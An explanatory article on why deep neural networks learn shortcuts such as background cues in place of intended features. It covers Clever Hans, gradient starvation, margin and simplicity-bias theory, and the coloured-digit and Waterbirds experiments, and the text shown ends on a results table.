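# Why deep learning models can appear to learn complex concepts while relying on superficial correlations

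## What a shortcut is and how a network can pass a test with one

In deep learning, a program called a deep neural network learns a task, such as naming the animal in a photograph, from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. These networks have scored well on tests of object recognition, medical diagnosis and reading, but some of them reached their answers in ways that nobody intended. Networks that seemed to recognise cows depended heavily on grass, and one that seemed to detect pneumonia depended partly on which hospital took the X-ray. Researchers call a rule that relies on such properties a shortcut. It works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it does not use what the designers of the task meant to test. The property that defines the concept, such as the body of the cow, is the intended feature. Any other property that accompanies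 the label in the training data, such as the grass, is a cue.

### How a network learns

A network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph enters as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces every negative sum with zero. The resulting list of numbers is that layer's representation of the photograph, and it becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for each label, such as 0.8 for "cow" and 0.2 for "camel".

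The weights start at random values, so the network's first answers are worthless. A loss function measures how bad they are. For classification, the usual loss on one image is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9, about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5, and 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. An optimiser calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2017) calls this process the training loop. It typically runs tens of times over thousands of examples.

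Nothing in the training loop checks why the network gave an answer. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), Ye, Zheng and colleagues write the training loss as an average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *f*(*x*) is the network's output for image *x* and *y* is the label. This loss does not separate the background from the rest of *x*, so if grass helps to lower the loss, the optimiser will adjust the weights until the output depends on grass. Trained networks also tend to rely on whatever is easiest to compute, which is called simplicity bias.

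Having many layers does not mean that a network has grasped a concept. Chollet writes that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers and is "not a reference to any kind of 'deeper' understanding". The usual account of a trained image network can suggest otherwise, because it describes early layers that respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones that respond to textures and parts, and final ones that respond to whole objects. *Understanding Depth in Deep Learning* (2020) finds that "deep" is used to mean "layered", "knowledgeable" and "impenetrable", but by "knowledgeable" it means accurate on certain tasks, and a network can achieve that accuracy with a shortcut. Extra layers do not filter out the cue either. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, so a late layer can detect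 a meadow as well as it can detect a cow.

### What a test score measures

Developers test a network on images it was not trained on. Most often they split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is called an internal test. An external test uses data from a source that contributed nothing to training, such as another hospital or photo archive.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It misleads when one label is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, a program that calls everybody healthy is 95% accurate. Medical studies therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, while guessing or calling everybody healthy gives 0.5.

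If the same cue appears in both the training and test data, neither score shows whether a network relies on it. For example, a test set might contain 500 cows and 500 camels, 95% of them on their usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels), with the same pattern in the training photographs. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" would label that 95% correctly while ignoring the animal.

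| Test set | Cows on grass / sand | Camels on sand / grass | Correct out of 1,000 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (95% usual background) | 475 / 25 | 475 / 25 | 950 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Balanced backgrounds | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 500 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 25 / 475 | 25 / 475 | 50 | 5% | 0.05 |

The accuracy of this rule equals the share of animals on their usual background. A random split gives the test set roughly the same share as the training set, so the rule scores 95% on the internal test, and a larger internal test would only estimate that score more precisely. A network that recognised the animals but failed on 50 photographs because the animal was too far away would also score 95%.

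The two would differ in where their errors fall. The background rule gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, so its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero even on the internal test. But testers would see this only if they suspected the background and sorted the photographs by it. Sorting would not help if all 1,000 animals stood on their usual background.

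*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes real networks that make errors of this type. Some fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one labelled a green hillside with no animal on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

External tests help, but they give only indirect evidence of a shortcut. A second archive of holiday photographs will probably also show cows on grass, so a model that relies on the grass can still score well. A score can also fall for other reasons, such as a blurry camera, which makes the task harder for any model. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which deals with detectors of faked speech, distinguishes a general change in conditions, which degrades every model, from a shortcut, which produces a selective failure. Fragility on new data is therefore a symptom of a shortcut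 but does not define one. To diagnose a shortcut, an experimenter must change the cue and leave the intended feature alone, as the balanced and swapped tests do.

### Definitions of a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. To illustrate it, they trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

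Some rules work only on the training pictures, such as a list of every picture with its label. Learning such a rule is called overfitting, and an internal test catches it because the rule fails on new pictures. Other rules also pass the internal test. In the star and moon data, at least three do: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Shape is the intended rule, and the only one of the three that still works when the experimenter moves the objects or changes their size. The network had learned position, so it did no better than guessing once position no longer indicated the answer.

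The network had learned a good solution, because position was enough to solve the problem as the training data posed it. The people who drew the pictures preferred shape, but *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the paper's authors, points out that there was no reason to expect the network to share that preference.

The phrase "harder conditions" makes this definition vague. No rule works under every change of conditions; even a good cow detector fails in the dark. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) argue that if a correlation had to hold in all possible data, every correlation would count as spurious, yet researchers rarely specify which new conditions they mean. A claim that a model has learned a shortcut is therefore unclear unless it specifies the change in conditions.

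A formal version at least makes that change explicit. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part and a spurious part and compare two distributions, one for training and one for deployment. The spurious part meets two conditions:

- In training, P(*y* | core, spurious) ≠ P(*y* | core): it carries information about the label *y* that the core part lacks.
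- In deployment, P(*y* | core, spurious) = P(*y* | core): it carries no such information.

Shortcut learning then means that the model relies on the spurious part. Suppose fog blurs some photographs so badly that the animal's outline fits a cow and a camel equally well. The outline alone gives a probability of 0.5 for "cow". Grass raises that probability to 0.95 in the training data but leaves it at 0.5 where backgrounds are balanced, so the background is spurious under the definition.

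Without the fog, every animal is in plain view and its body settles the label. The background then adds no information, even in training, so the first condition fails, yet a network could still learn to rely on the grass. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in words, gives a definition that covers this case. It requires only that task and cue occur together in training, and is otherwise based on behaviour. The robot trains on task A with cue A and on task B with cue B, and is then tested with the pairs crossed. The "shortcut rate" is the share of test episodes in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. For cows and camels, the crossed test swaps the backgrounds.

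In their own experiment, Tanaka and colleagues could change the input and be certain that the right answer stayed the same. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a numerical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order does not affect the outcome. Yet the stretching reduced the R² of a model that used all the available features from 0.85 to 0.23. R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions account for. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 before and after the stretching. Since the correct predictions had not changed, a harder test cannot explain the first model's drop.

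### Clever Hans

Psychologists encountered the same problem with a horse. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums, spelled words and identified dates. A commission of 13 people examined the performance in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then took over the investigation, and his report, *Clever Hans*, describes what he varied.

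Pfungst first tested whether Hans could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had to tap the number on a card, which in some trials nobody present could see. He got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number and 8% of 49 when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when they knew the sum. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he still managed to see the questioner, and in 2 of the 35 in which he certainly did not.

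The remaining possibility was a visible cue from the questioner. Pfungst found that people unknowingly leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. He could make the horse fail by deliberately suppressing these movements, and make it respond as he pleased by producing them.

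Bringing in new questioners had not exposed the cue, because those who knew the answer, and for whom Hans performed well, made the same movements. In this respect, the check resembled an internal test. Hans had a rather impressive skill at reading these movements, but he was not doing arithmetic. Machine learning researchers now speak of a "Clever Hans effect" when a model gets the right answers from a cue.

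### Three meanings of "superficial"

People who say that networks rely on superficial correlations may mean that the cue is easy to compute, that it has no causal connection to the label, or that the designer did not have it in mind. Often all three are true, as when a network recognizes cows by the grass around them, but a cue can also fit one description without fitting the others.

A program that sorts pictures of traffic lights into red and green can use colour, which is among the easiest features of an image to compute. Colour is not a shortcut here, because it determines the right answer and is what the designer wanted the program to use. How easy a feature is to use also depends on the network. The position rule for stars and moons was easy for a fully connected network to learn, but Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small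 filters all over the image, would prevent it from using that rule. Networks also pick up fine-grained patterns that are almost invisible to people.

In the causal sense, which comes from statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a confounder, a further factor that affects both. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide, even though changing the brightness would not change the tide. This correlation is spurious by definition, but it is also stable and useful, and somebody who only wants a tide forecast might choose it deliberately.

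A detector of abusive comments can go wrong in the opposite way. Much online abuse is aimed at minorities, so mentions of those groups correlate with abuse, a link that Bell and Wang describe as true, stable and non-spurious. A detector that exploits this link will flag harmless comments containing the word "gay" or "lesbian", as existing systems have often done. It is meant to detect abuse but partly detects a topic. An external test might not reveal this, since the same link would probably hold in the new data. Measuring accuracy on harmless comments that mention these groups would reveal it.

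*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, and argues that one should include ease of learning as well as the unreliable, non-causal link. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see why researchers objected to particular correlations. In 126 papers (44%) the reason was that the correlation did not carry over to new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it did harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it; many papers gave more than one reason. Only 12 relied on a causal definition. So when a machine-learning paper calls a correlation spurious, it most likely means that the correlation holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere, and the paper may not have established anything about causes.

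## Theory of why training favours easy cues

Gradient descent, the procedure that lowers the loss step by step, can favour a cue even when the intended feature is the better predictor. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

### A worked example

Logistic regression is a network with one layer. Suppose every example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The intended feature *x*₁ always equals *y*. The cue *x*₂ equals 3*y* in 95% of the examples and −3*y* in the other 5%, which are the exceptions. In the photographs of cows and camels, *x*₁ would be the animal and *x*₂ a conspicuous background that usually matches it.

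The model computes a score, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and gives the correct label the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*ys*)). With the usual loss, −log *p*, each example pushes a weight by (1 − *p*) × *y* × *x*, where *x* is the feature that the weight multiplies. The average push over all examples is the negative of the gradient, and a step of size 1 adds this average to the weight.

Both weights start at zero, so *p* is 0.5 for every example. The first gradients are:

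- intended feature: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- cue: 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

The cue's size more than makes up for its occasional errors. After one step, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on typical examples and 0.03 on exceptions. Each typical example now contributes almost nothing to the gradient on the intended feature, because 1 − *p* is only 0.01. That gradient falls to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.97, or about 0.06, and more than four fifths of it comes from the exceptions. It would still have been 0.38 without the cue, and 0.007 with a cue that was always right.

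| Steps taken | Weight on intended feature | Weight on cue | *ys*, typical example | *ys*, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 3.64 | −2.14 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 |

The model classifies an example correctly when *ys* is positive. It gets every exception wrong until the 23rd step, but the exceptions keep raising the weight on the intended feature and lowering the weight on the cue. With long training, the cue's weight settles near 0.49, while the intended feature's weight keeps growing slowly and eventually outweighs it. This linear model would therefore eventually classify every example correctly, and its early reliance on the cue would matter only if training stopped too soon.

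A large network may never recover in this way. The gradient for the intended feature can become too weak for the network to learn that feature, or the network can fit the exceptions another way.

### Gradient starvation

The drop from 0.5 to 0.06 is an example of gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Once a network can use one feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example stops providing a gradient for learning other features.

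Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formalised this in *Gradient Starvation*. Each feature has a strength, *s*, which measures how prominent it is in the way the untrained network responds to the training data, and a response, *z*, which measures how much the trained network's output depends on it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2 (d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0). They proved that this happens whenever feature 1 is stronger and both features occur in the same examples. The proof covers two features, two classes and a network in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an approximation in which a very wide network's weights change so little during training that its output is a linear function of them.

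In their simplest experiment, which does not depend on that approximation, they trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the crescents. With this change, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

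Pezeshki and colleagues also tried to remove the cause. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights. They replaced it with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming extremely confident because of one feature. They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Gender was the misleading cue, because blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was 40% with ordinary training and 83% with the new penalty, in a version with four settings to tune. The photographs were the same in both cases, so this is decent evidence that the usual loss is part of the problem.

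Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn chess or learn to follow arrows, and either would bring the loss to zero. Following the arrows is easier, and once the network does so, the loss provides no training signal for learning chess, even though the book contains all the information needed.

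### Memorising the exceptions

The chess book has no exceptions to the easy cue, but real datasets usually have some. In the worked example, the exceptions stopped the model from relying on the cue. They may not do the same for a large network, because it can memorise each exception separately.

The argument depends on the margin (*ys* in the table), which is how far an example lies on the correct side. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends, given enough time, towards the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In the worked example, a weight of 1 on the intended feature and 0 on the cue meets this margin requirement with a sum of squares of 1.

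Now suppose that each photograph also has details that no other photograph shares, such as an odd pattern of leaves, and that the model can put weights on them. It could put a weight of 1/3 on the cue and none on the animal. This would add only 1/9 to the sum of squared weights and give typical examples a margin of 1. The exceptions would have a margin of −1, and each would need another 2 from its own details. If those details have a squared length of *L*, correcting one exception adds 4/*L* to the sum. With 50 exceptions in 1,000 photographs, the sum is 1/9 + 200/*L*. Whenever *L* is above 225, this is less than 1, the sum for the solution that uses the animal alone, so that solution is no longer the smallest. The model can fit all the training data with the cue and some memorised details, but those details don't help it classify a new cow on sand.

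Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in practice in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data. The researchers trained networks of different widths on the CelebA hair task and gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group accuracy of 74%. The widest fitted all of it and had better average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was below 40%. They found a similar result on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatching backgrounds. Without the extra weight, the rare groups did badly at every network size, so using a small network is not enough on its own.

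Their theorem concerns a linear model with many added noise features, which it can use to memorise training examples. With enough of these features, the model is wrong on at least two thirds of new examples in the worst group. With none, and with extra weight on the rare groups, it is wrong on less than a quarter. The conditions are rather extreme, since at most one training example in 2,001 is an exception to the cue and the intended feature is much noisier than the cue. A model that used the intended feature would therefore have to memorise a fixed share of all the examples, whereas one that used the cue would have to memorise only the exceptions.

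This account predicts that deleting typical examples will help, because there will be fewer of them to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut the CelebA training set to 3.4% of its size to make all groups equal in size, and a large network then reached a worst-group accuracy of 85%. In their simulations with balanced groups, larger models did better than smaller ones, even on the worst group. Size is harmful only when there is both a strong cue and rare exceptions to it. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) finds that in regression, where the model predicts a number, extra size generally improves or stabilises performance on minority groups.

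### Explanations based on margins

In Sagawa and colleagues' theorem the intended feature is noisy, so there is a good statistical reason for a model to use the cue as well. But when a cow is clearly visible, its shape is enough to determine the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models still rely on the background in such cases. It considers only tasks that ought to be easy: the intended feature determines the label, a linear boundary can separate the classes, and the cue takes only two values and is sometimes wrong. The worked example above is the simplest task of this kind, and its max-margin solution ignores the cue.

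Nagarajan and colleagues identified two properties of the data that nevertheless lead linear models to use the cue. The first is "statistical skew", which arises because typical examples outnumber exceptions. Gradient descent therefore puts weight on the cue early and takes a very long time to make its influence negligible. The table shows this on a small scale. The second, "geometric skew", affects even the max-margin solution. Real animals vary, and separating many varied examples takes larger weights than separating a few. A model can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the many typical examples and the remaining features for the few exceptions. The researchers also proved that, in these easy tasks, a linear model does not rely on the cue if the data have neither skew.

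Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a model can memorise without being oversized. Their data resemble the worked example, with a cue of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, plus 298 features of pure noise. They trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. It classified all the training data correctly, with a loss of about one billionth, so training had not got stuck. On new data in which the cue was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even though one of its 300 inputs always gave the correct label.

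The squares of an exception's 298 noise values add up to about 298. If the noise values of two different examples are multiplied pair by pair, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and their sum is only around 17 in size. The model can therefore use the noise to memorise exceptions, because weights built from their own noise raise their margins a lot and disturb the other examples only a little. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a large enough cue, few enough exceptions and enough noise features, the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the intended feature.

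Puli and colleagues attribute the reliance on easy cues to the preference for large margins. When a model uses the cue, typical examples have much larger margins than exceptions, and the max-margin solution allows this. In their linear task, if all margins had to be equal and there were more examples than weights, only a model using the intended feature could meet the requirement. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a chosen value, and these reduced reliance on cues in several image and language tasks. Like the penalty on outputs, these losses helped without anybody labelling the cue in the training data.

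### Simplicity bias

In these linear examples the cue has an advantage because it is large. Nonlinear networks can also favour a feature because the rule for using it is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature. A model needs one cut if all positive examples lie to the right of zero on an axis and all negative ones to the left, but four if the two classes alternate along the axis in five bands, or "slabs".

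Researchers trained networks on data containing both simple and complex features, each sufficient to classify every example. To find out which a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones well, so lack of capacity does not explain the result.

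The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these combined images used only the digit, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A network loses little on an internal test by relying on the simpler of two perfect features. But Shah and colleagues found that small networks relied on the simple feature even when it was worse. They added noise to it so that it could support only 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could support 100%. The networks still scored about 95%, even after a search over many training settings. Training several networks and combining their answers did not help, because they all relied on the same feature.

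The accompanying theorem is narrower than the experiments. It covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one straight-cut feature, one three-slab feature and random noise. It shows that after brief training, the weights on the straight-cut feature are large, while those on the slab feature have barely changed.

### A cue that suppresses the intended feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows a small, ordinary nonlinear network through training as it learns its own features, which neither the starvation theorem nor the margin theorems do. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent that uses a fresh batch of examples at each step.

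Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers, which SGD trains together.

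Early in training, each hidden unit's incoming weight on the cue comes to have the same sign as its outgoing weight. From then on, each weight makes the other grow faster, so the response to the cue grows exponentially. The response to XOR, the intended feature, also grows, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. Once the network becomes confident on the typical examples, their gradients shrink, and the growth of the XOR response drops exponentially as the cue gets stronger. By the time the network has seen about as much data as it would have needed to learn XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on typical examples and zero on exceptions.

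This result requires exceptions to become vanishingly rare as *d* grows (λ must be much smaller than 1/log *d*). If their share stays fixed, the exceptions eventually stop the cue's growth and reverse it. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of exceptions, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network then split into one group of units that responded to XOR and another that responded to the cue, so it had learned the intended feature without forgetting the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that methods that retrain only the last layer depend on this.

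They also worked out an idealised version with a single hidden unit, in which the XOR response grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ) once the cue has levelled off. The rate is about 0.28 if 5% of the examples are exceptions (λ = 0.05) and about 0.014 if 0.1% are, so training would have to run roughly twenty times as long in the second case. In practice, whether a network learns the concept may depend on when its developers stop training.

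*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* adds a factor missing from the other accounts, the randomness of training itself. It treats training examples as players in a game. Each player's strategy is to train either the part of the network that detects the cue or the part that detects the intended feature, and strategies become more common the more they lower the loss. In this game, computing gradients on the whole dataset favours the cue in the long run, while computing them on small random batches favours the intended feature. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

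The analysis assumes that the two parts of the network already exist, so it cannot explain how they form. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem does not contradict the analysis, because the theorem requires batches so large that each gives nearly the same gradient as the full data. The effect of batch size is worth testing on larger networks before anyone relies on it.

### What depth does

Most of these results hold with only one hidden layer, and some with none, so depth is not the origin of the problem, but it can make the problem worse. Suppose that each feature in the worked example passes through two weights in a row, whose product replaces the original single weight. The gradient on either weight is then the old gradient multiplied by the other weight, so the product grows faster when the weights are already large.

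In this example, both products start at 0.0001 and the optimiser takes very small steps, with the gradients held at their earlier values of 1.35 for the cue and 0.5 for the other feature. With single weights, the cue's weight grows 2.7 times as fast as the other. With chains of two equal weights, the cue's product is about 77 times as large as the other by the time it reaches 0.1. With chains of three, it is about 300 times as large. The cue's early lead therefore grows with each added layer. This calculation covers only the start of training, and in a real network the features share weights instead of having separate chains.

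In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) directly tested the effect of network depth. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They used artificial data with two features, for which they could set both properties. In most experiments, they made one feature more available by making it larger in the input. They then compared a trained network's reliance on that feature with the reliance of the statistically best classifier, because some use of a cue can be justified when the intended feature is itself unreliable.

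When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. If it was sufficiently more available, they favoured it even when it was the worse predictor. In one set of experiments, the cue was 64 times as large as the intended feature but predicted the label only 85% of the time, against 90%. Excess reliance on the cue increased with the number of layers. Size had a similar effect in pictures. An 18-layer image network relied more on a large circle than on a smaller square, though the square's colour predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them so much.

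Hermann and colleagues also compared networks with and without nonlinear functions between the layers. The linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single nonlinear hidden layer produced a clear bias. They supported this with a proof for very wide two-layer networks, which again uses the neural tangent kernel. The proof relies on further approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure of sensitivity, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias better than its size.

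This seems to conflict with the results of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model failed badly. The results probably differ because the inputs in Hermann and colleagues' experiments contain only the two features, so a linear model has no noise it can use to memorise exceptions. Linear models can therefore avoid the cause of shortcut learning that Hermann and colleagues studied, but still rely on shortcuts when the inputs contain noise that lets them memorise exceptions.

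Outside such experiments, predictivity and availability are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured how available a cue was to a network and found that availability rose as the cue agreed more often with the label. A cue that nearly always matches the label is therefore both more predictive and more available, and making it less reliable in the training data would reduce both advantages.

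### Why the same bias can help

Researchers first valued simplicity bias as an explanation for why networks perform well. A large network can fit a training set with random labels, so it is large enough to memorise its training data. Yet networks trained on real labels usually do well on internal tests. A common explanation is that gradient descent finds simple functions before complicated ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites Rahaman and colleagues' finding that networks learn smooth, slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Since fitting noise and accidental details tends to require complicated functions, a network that learns simple functions first is less likely to fit them.

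Gradient starvation can protect a network in the same way. If the strongest features in the training data are also reliable in use, ignoring the weaker ones helps, because many of them may be accidental. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore describe starvation as possibly helpful as well as harmful. In the chess book example, following the red arrows is an excellent rule if future positions will also have them, but nothing in the book shows whether they will.

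Measures against the bias can therefore lower average accuracy. The penalty on outputs that doubled worst-group accuracy on the hair task reduced the average from 94.6% to 91.6%. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a related trade-off for linear regression. They measured reliance on a cue by replacing the intended feature with an unrelated one, such as a truck in place of a boat, and checking whether the output still followed the original label. With plenty of data and no penalty on large weights, the model essentially did not rely on the cue. A moderate penalty often improves the internal test score, but the penalty that gives the best score lies in a range where any increase also increases reliance on the cue. A developer who tunes the penalty by internal testing, as is normal, will therefore get a model that relies on the cue to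 some extent.

But simplicity bias does not always help, even on an internal test. Shah and colleagues' networks scored 95% on a task where 100% was possible, because they learned a simple but noisy feature instead of better ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* found that the bias can harm some groups even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, because one group is harder for the model to learn than another. The bias is useful when the intended rule is among the simplest that fit the data, as with red and green traffic lights, but training does not guarantee that the intended rule will be that simple.

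### Limits of the theory

The theorems describe linear models, networks with one hidden layer, or networks so wide that they behave almost linearly. None covers a modern image network trained on photographs, let alone one that starts from pretrained rather than random weights. The experiments go beyond these settings, but many of their images are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the lack of a general definition of a feature, which led researchers to use datasets such as coloured digits, where features are easier to define. The paper gives a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

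"Simple" also has several meanings in this literature. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces in a boundary, Bombari and Mondelli look at how much a feature varies along its main direction, and Hermann and colleagues vary a feature's size or the number of nonlinear steps needed to recover it. These measures can disagree. In the worked example, both features need one cut, so they are equally simple by Shah's measure, yet the first training step favours the cue because it is three times as large. Nobody can determine any of these quantities in advance for a hospital's mark on an X-ray or for the signs of pneumonia next to it. The theory makes it plausible that a network would use the mark, but only testing the trained network can establish that it does.

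## Experiments in which researchers plant or remove a cue

Researchers can test for a shortcut most directly when they control the dataset. They decide how often a cue accompanies each label in the training data, train a network, and then change only the cue in the test data, as in the example of cows and camels on swapped backgrounds. Training a second network without the cue shows whether a network can learn the intended feature.

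### Coloured digits

One of the simplest experiments uses MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), researchers gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another. They then switched the label on a random quarter of the images, so the shape of the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test data.

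| Rule or network | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the colour | 85% | 10% |
| Always follow the digit's shape | 75% | 75% |
| Network with ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network scored much like the colour rule. Its training score was slightly higher than any combination of colour and shape allows, so it probably memorised some individual images as well. The network trained on grey images came close to the 75% limit, so the digits were learnable and colour caused the ordinary network's failure.

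Colour was a better predictor than the intended feature in the training data, so any method that minimises training error should use it. This result therefore does not show that networks are biased towards easy cues. Testing for such a bias requires an intended feature that is at least as reliable as the cue.

### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset meets that condition, because the species of the bird determines the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and the land backgrounds show a forest. In the training data, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024)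 gives the size of each group:

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the test data, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. But Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training data when they report an average, so the average is roughly what an ordinary internal test would give.

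They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, in three ways. All three minimised the ordinary average loss.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until it fitted all the training data | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100% |
| With a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 7.1% |

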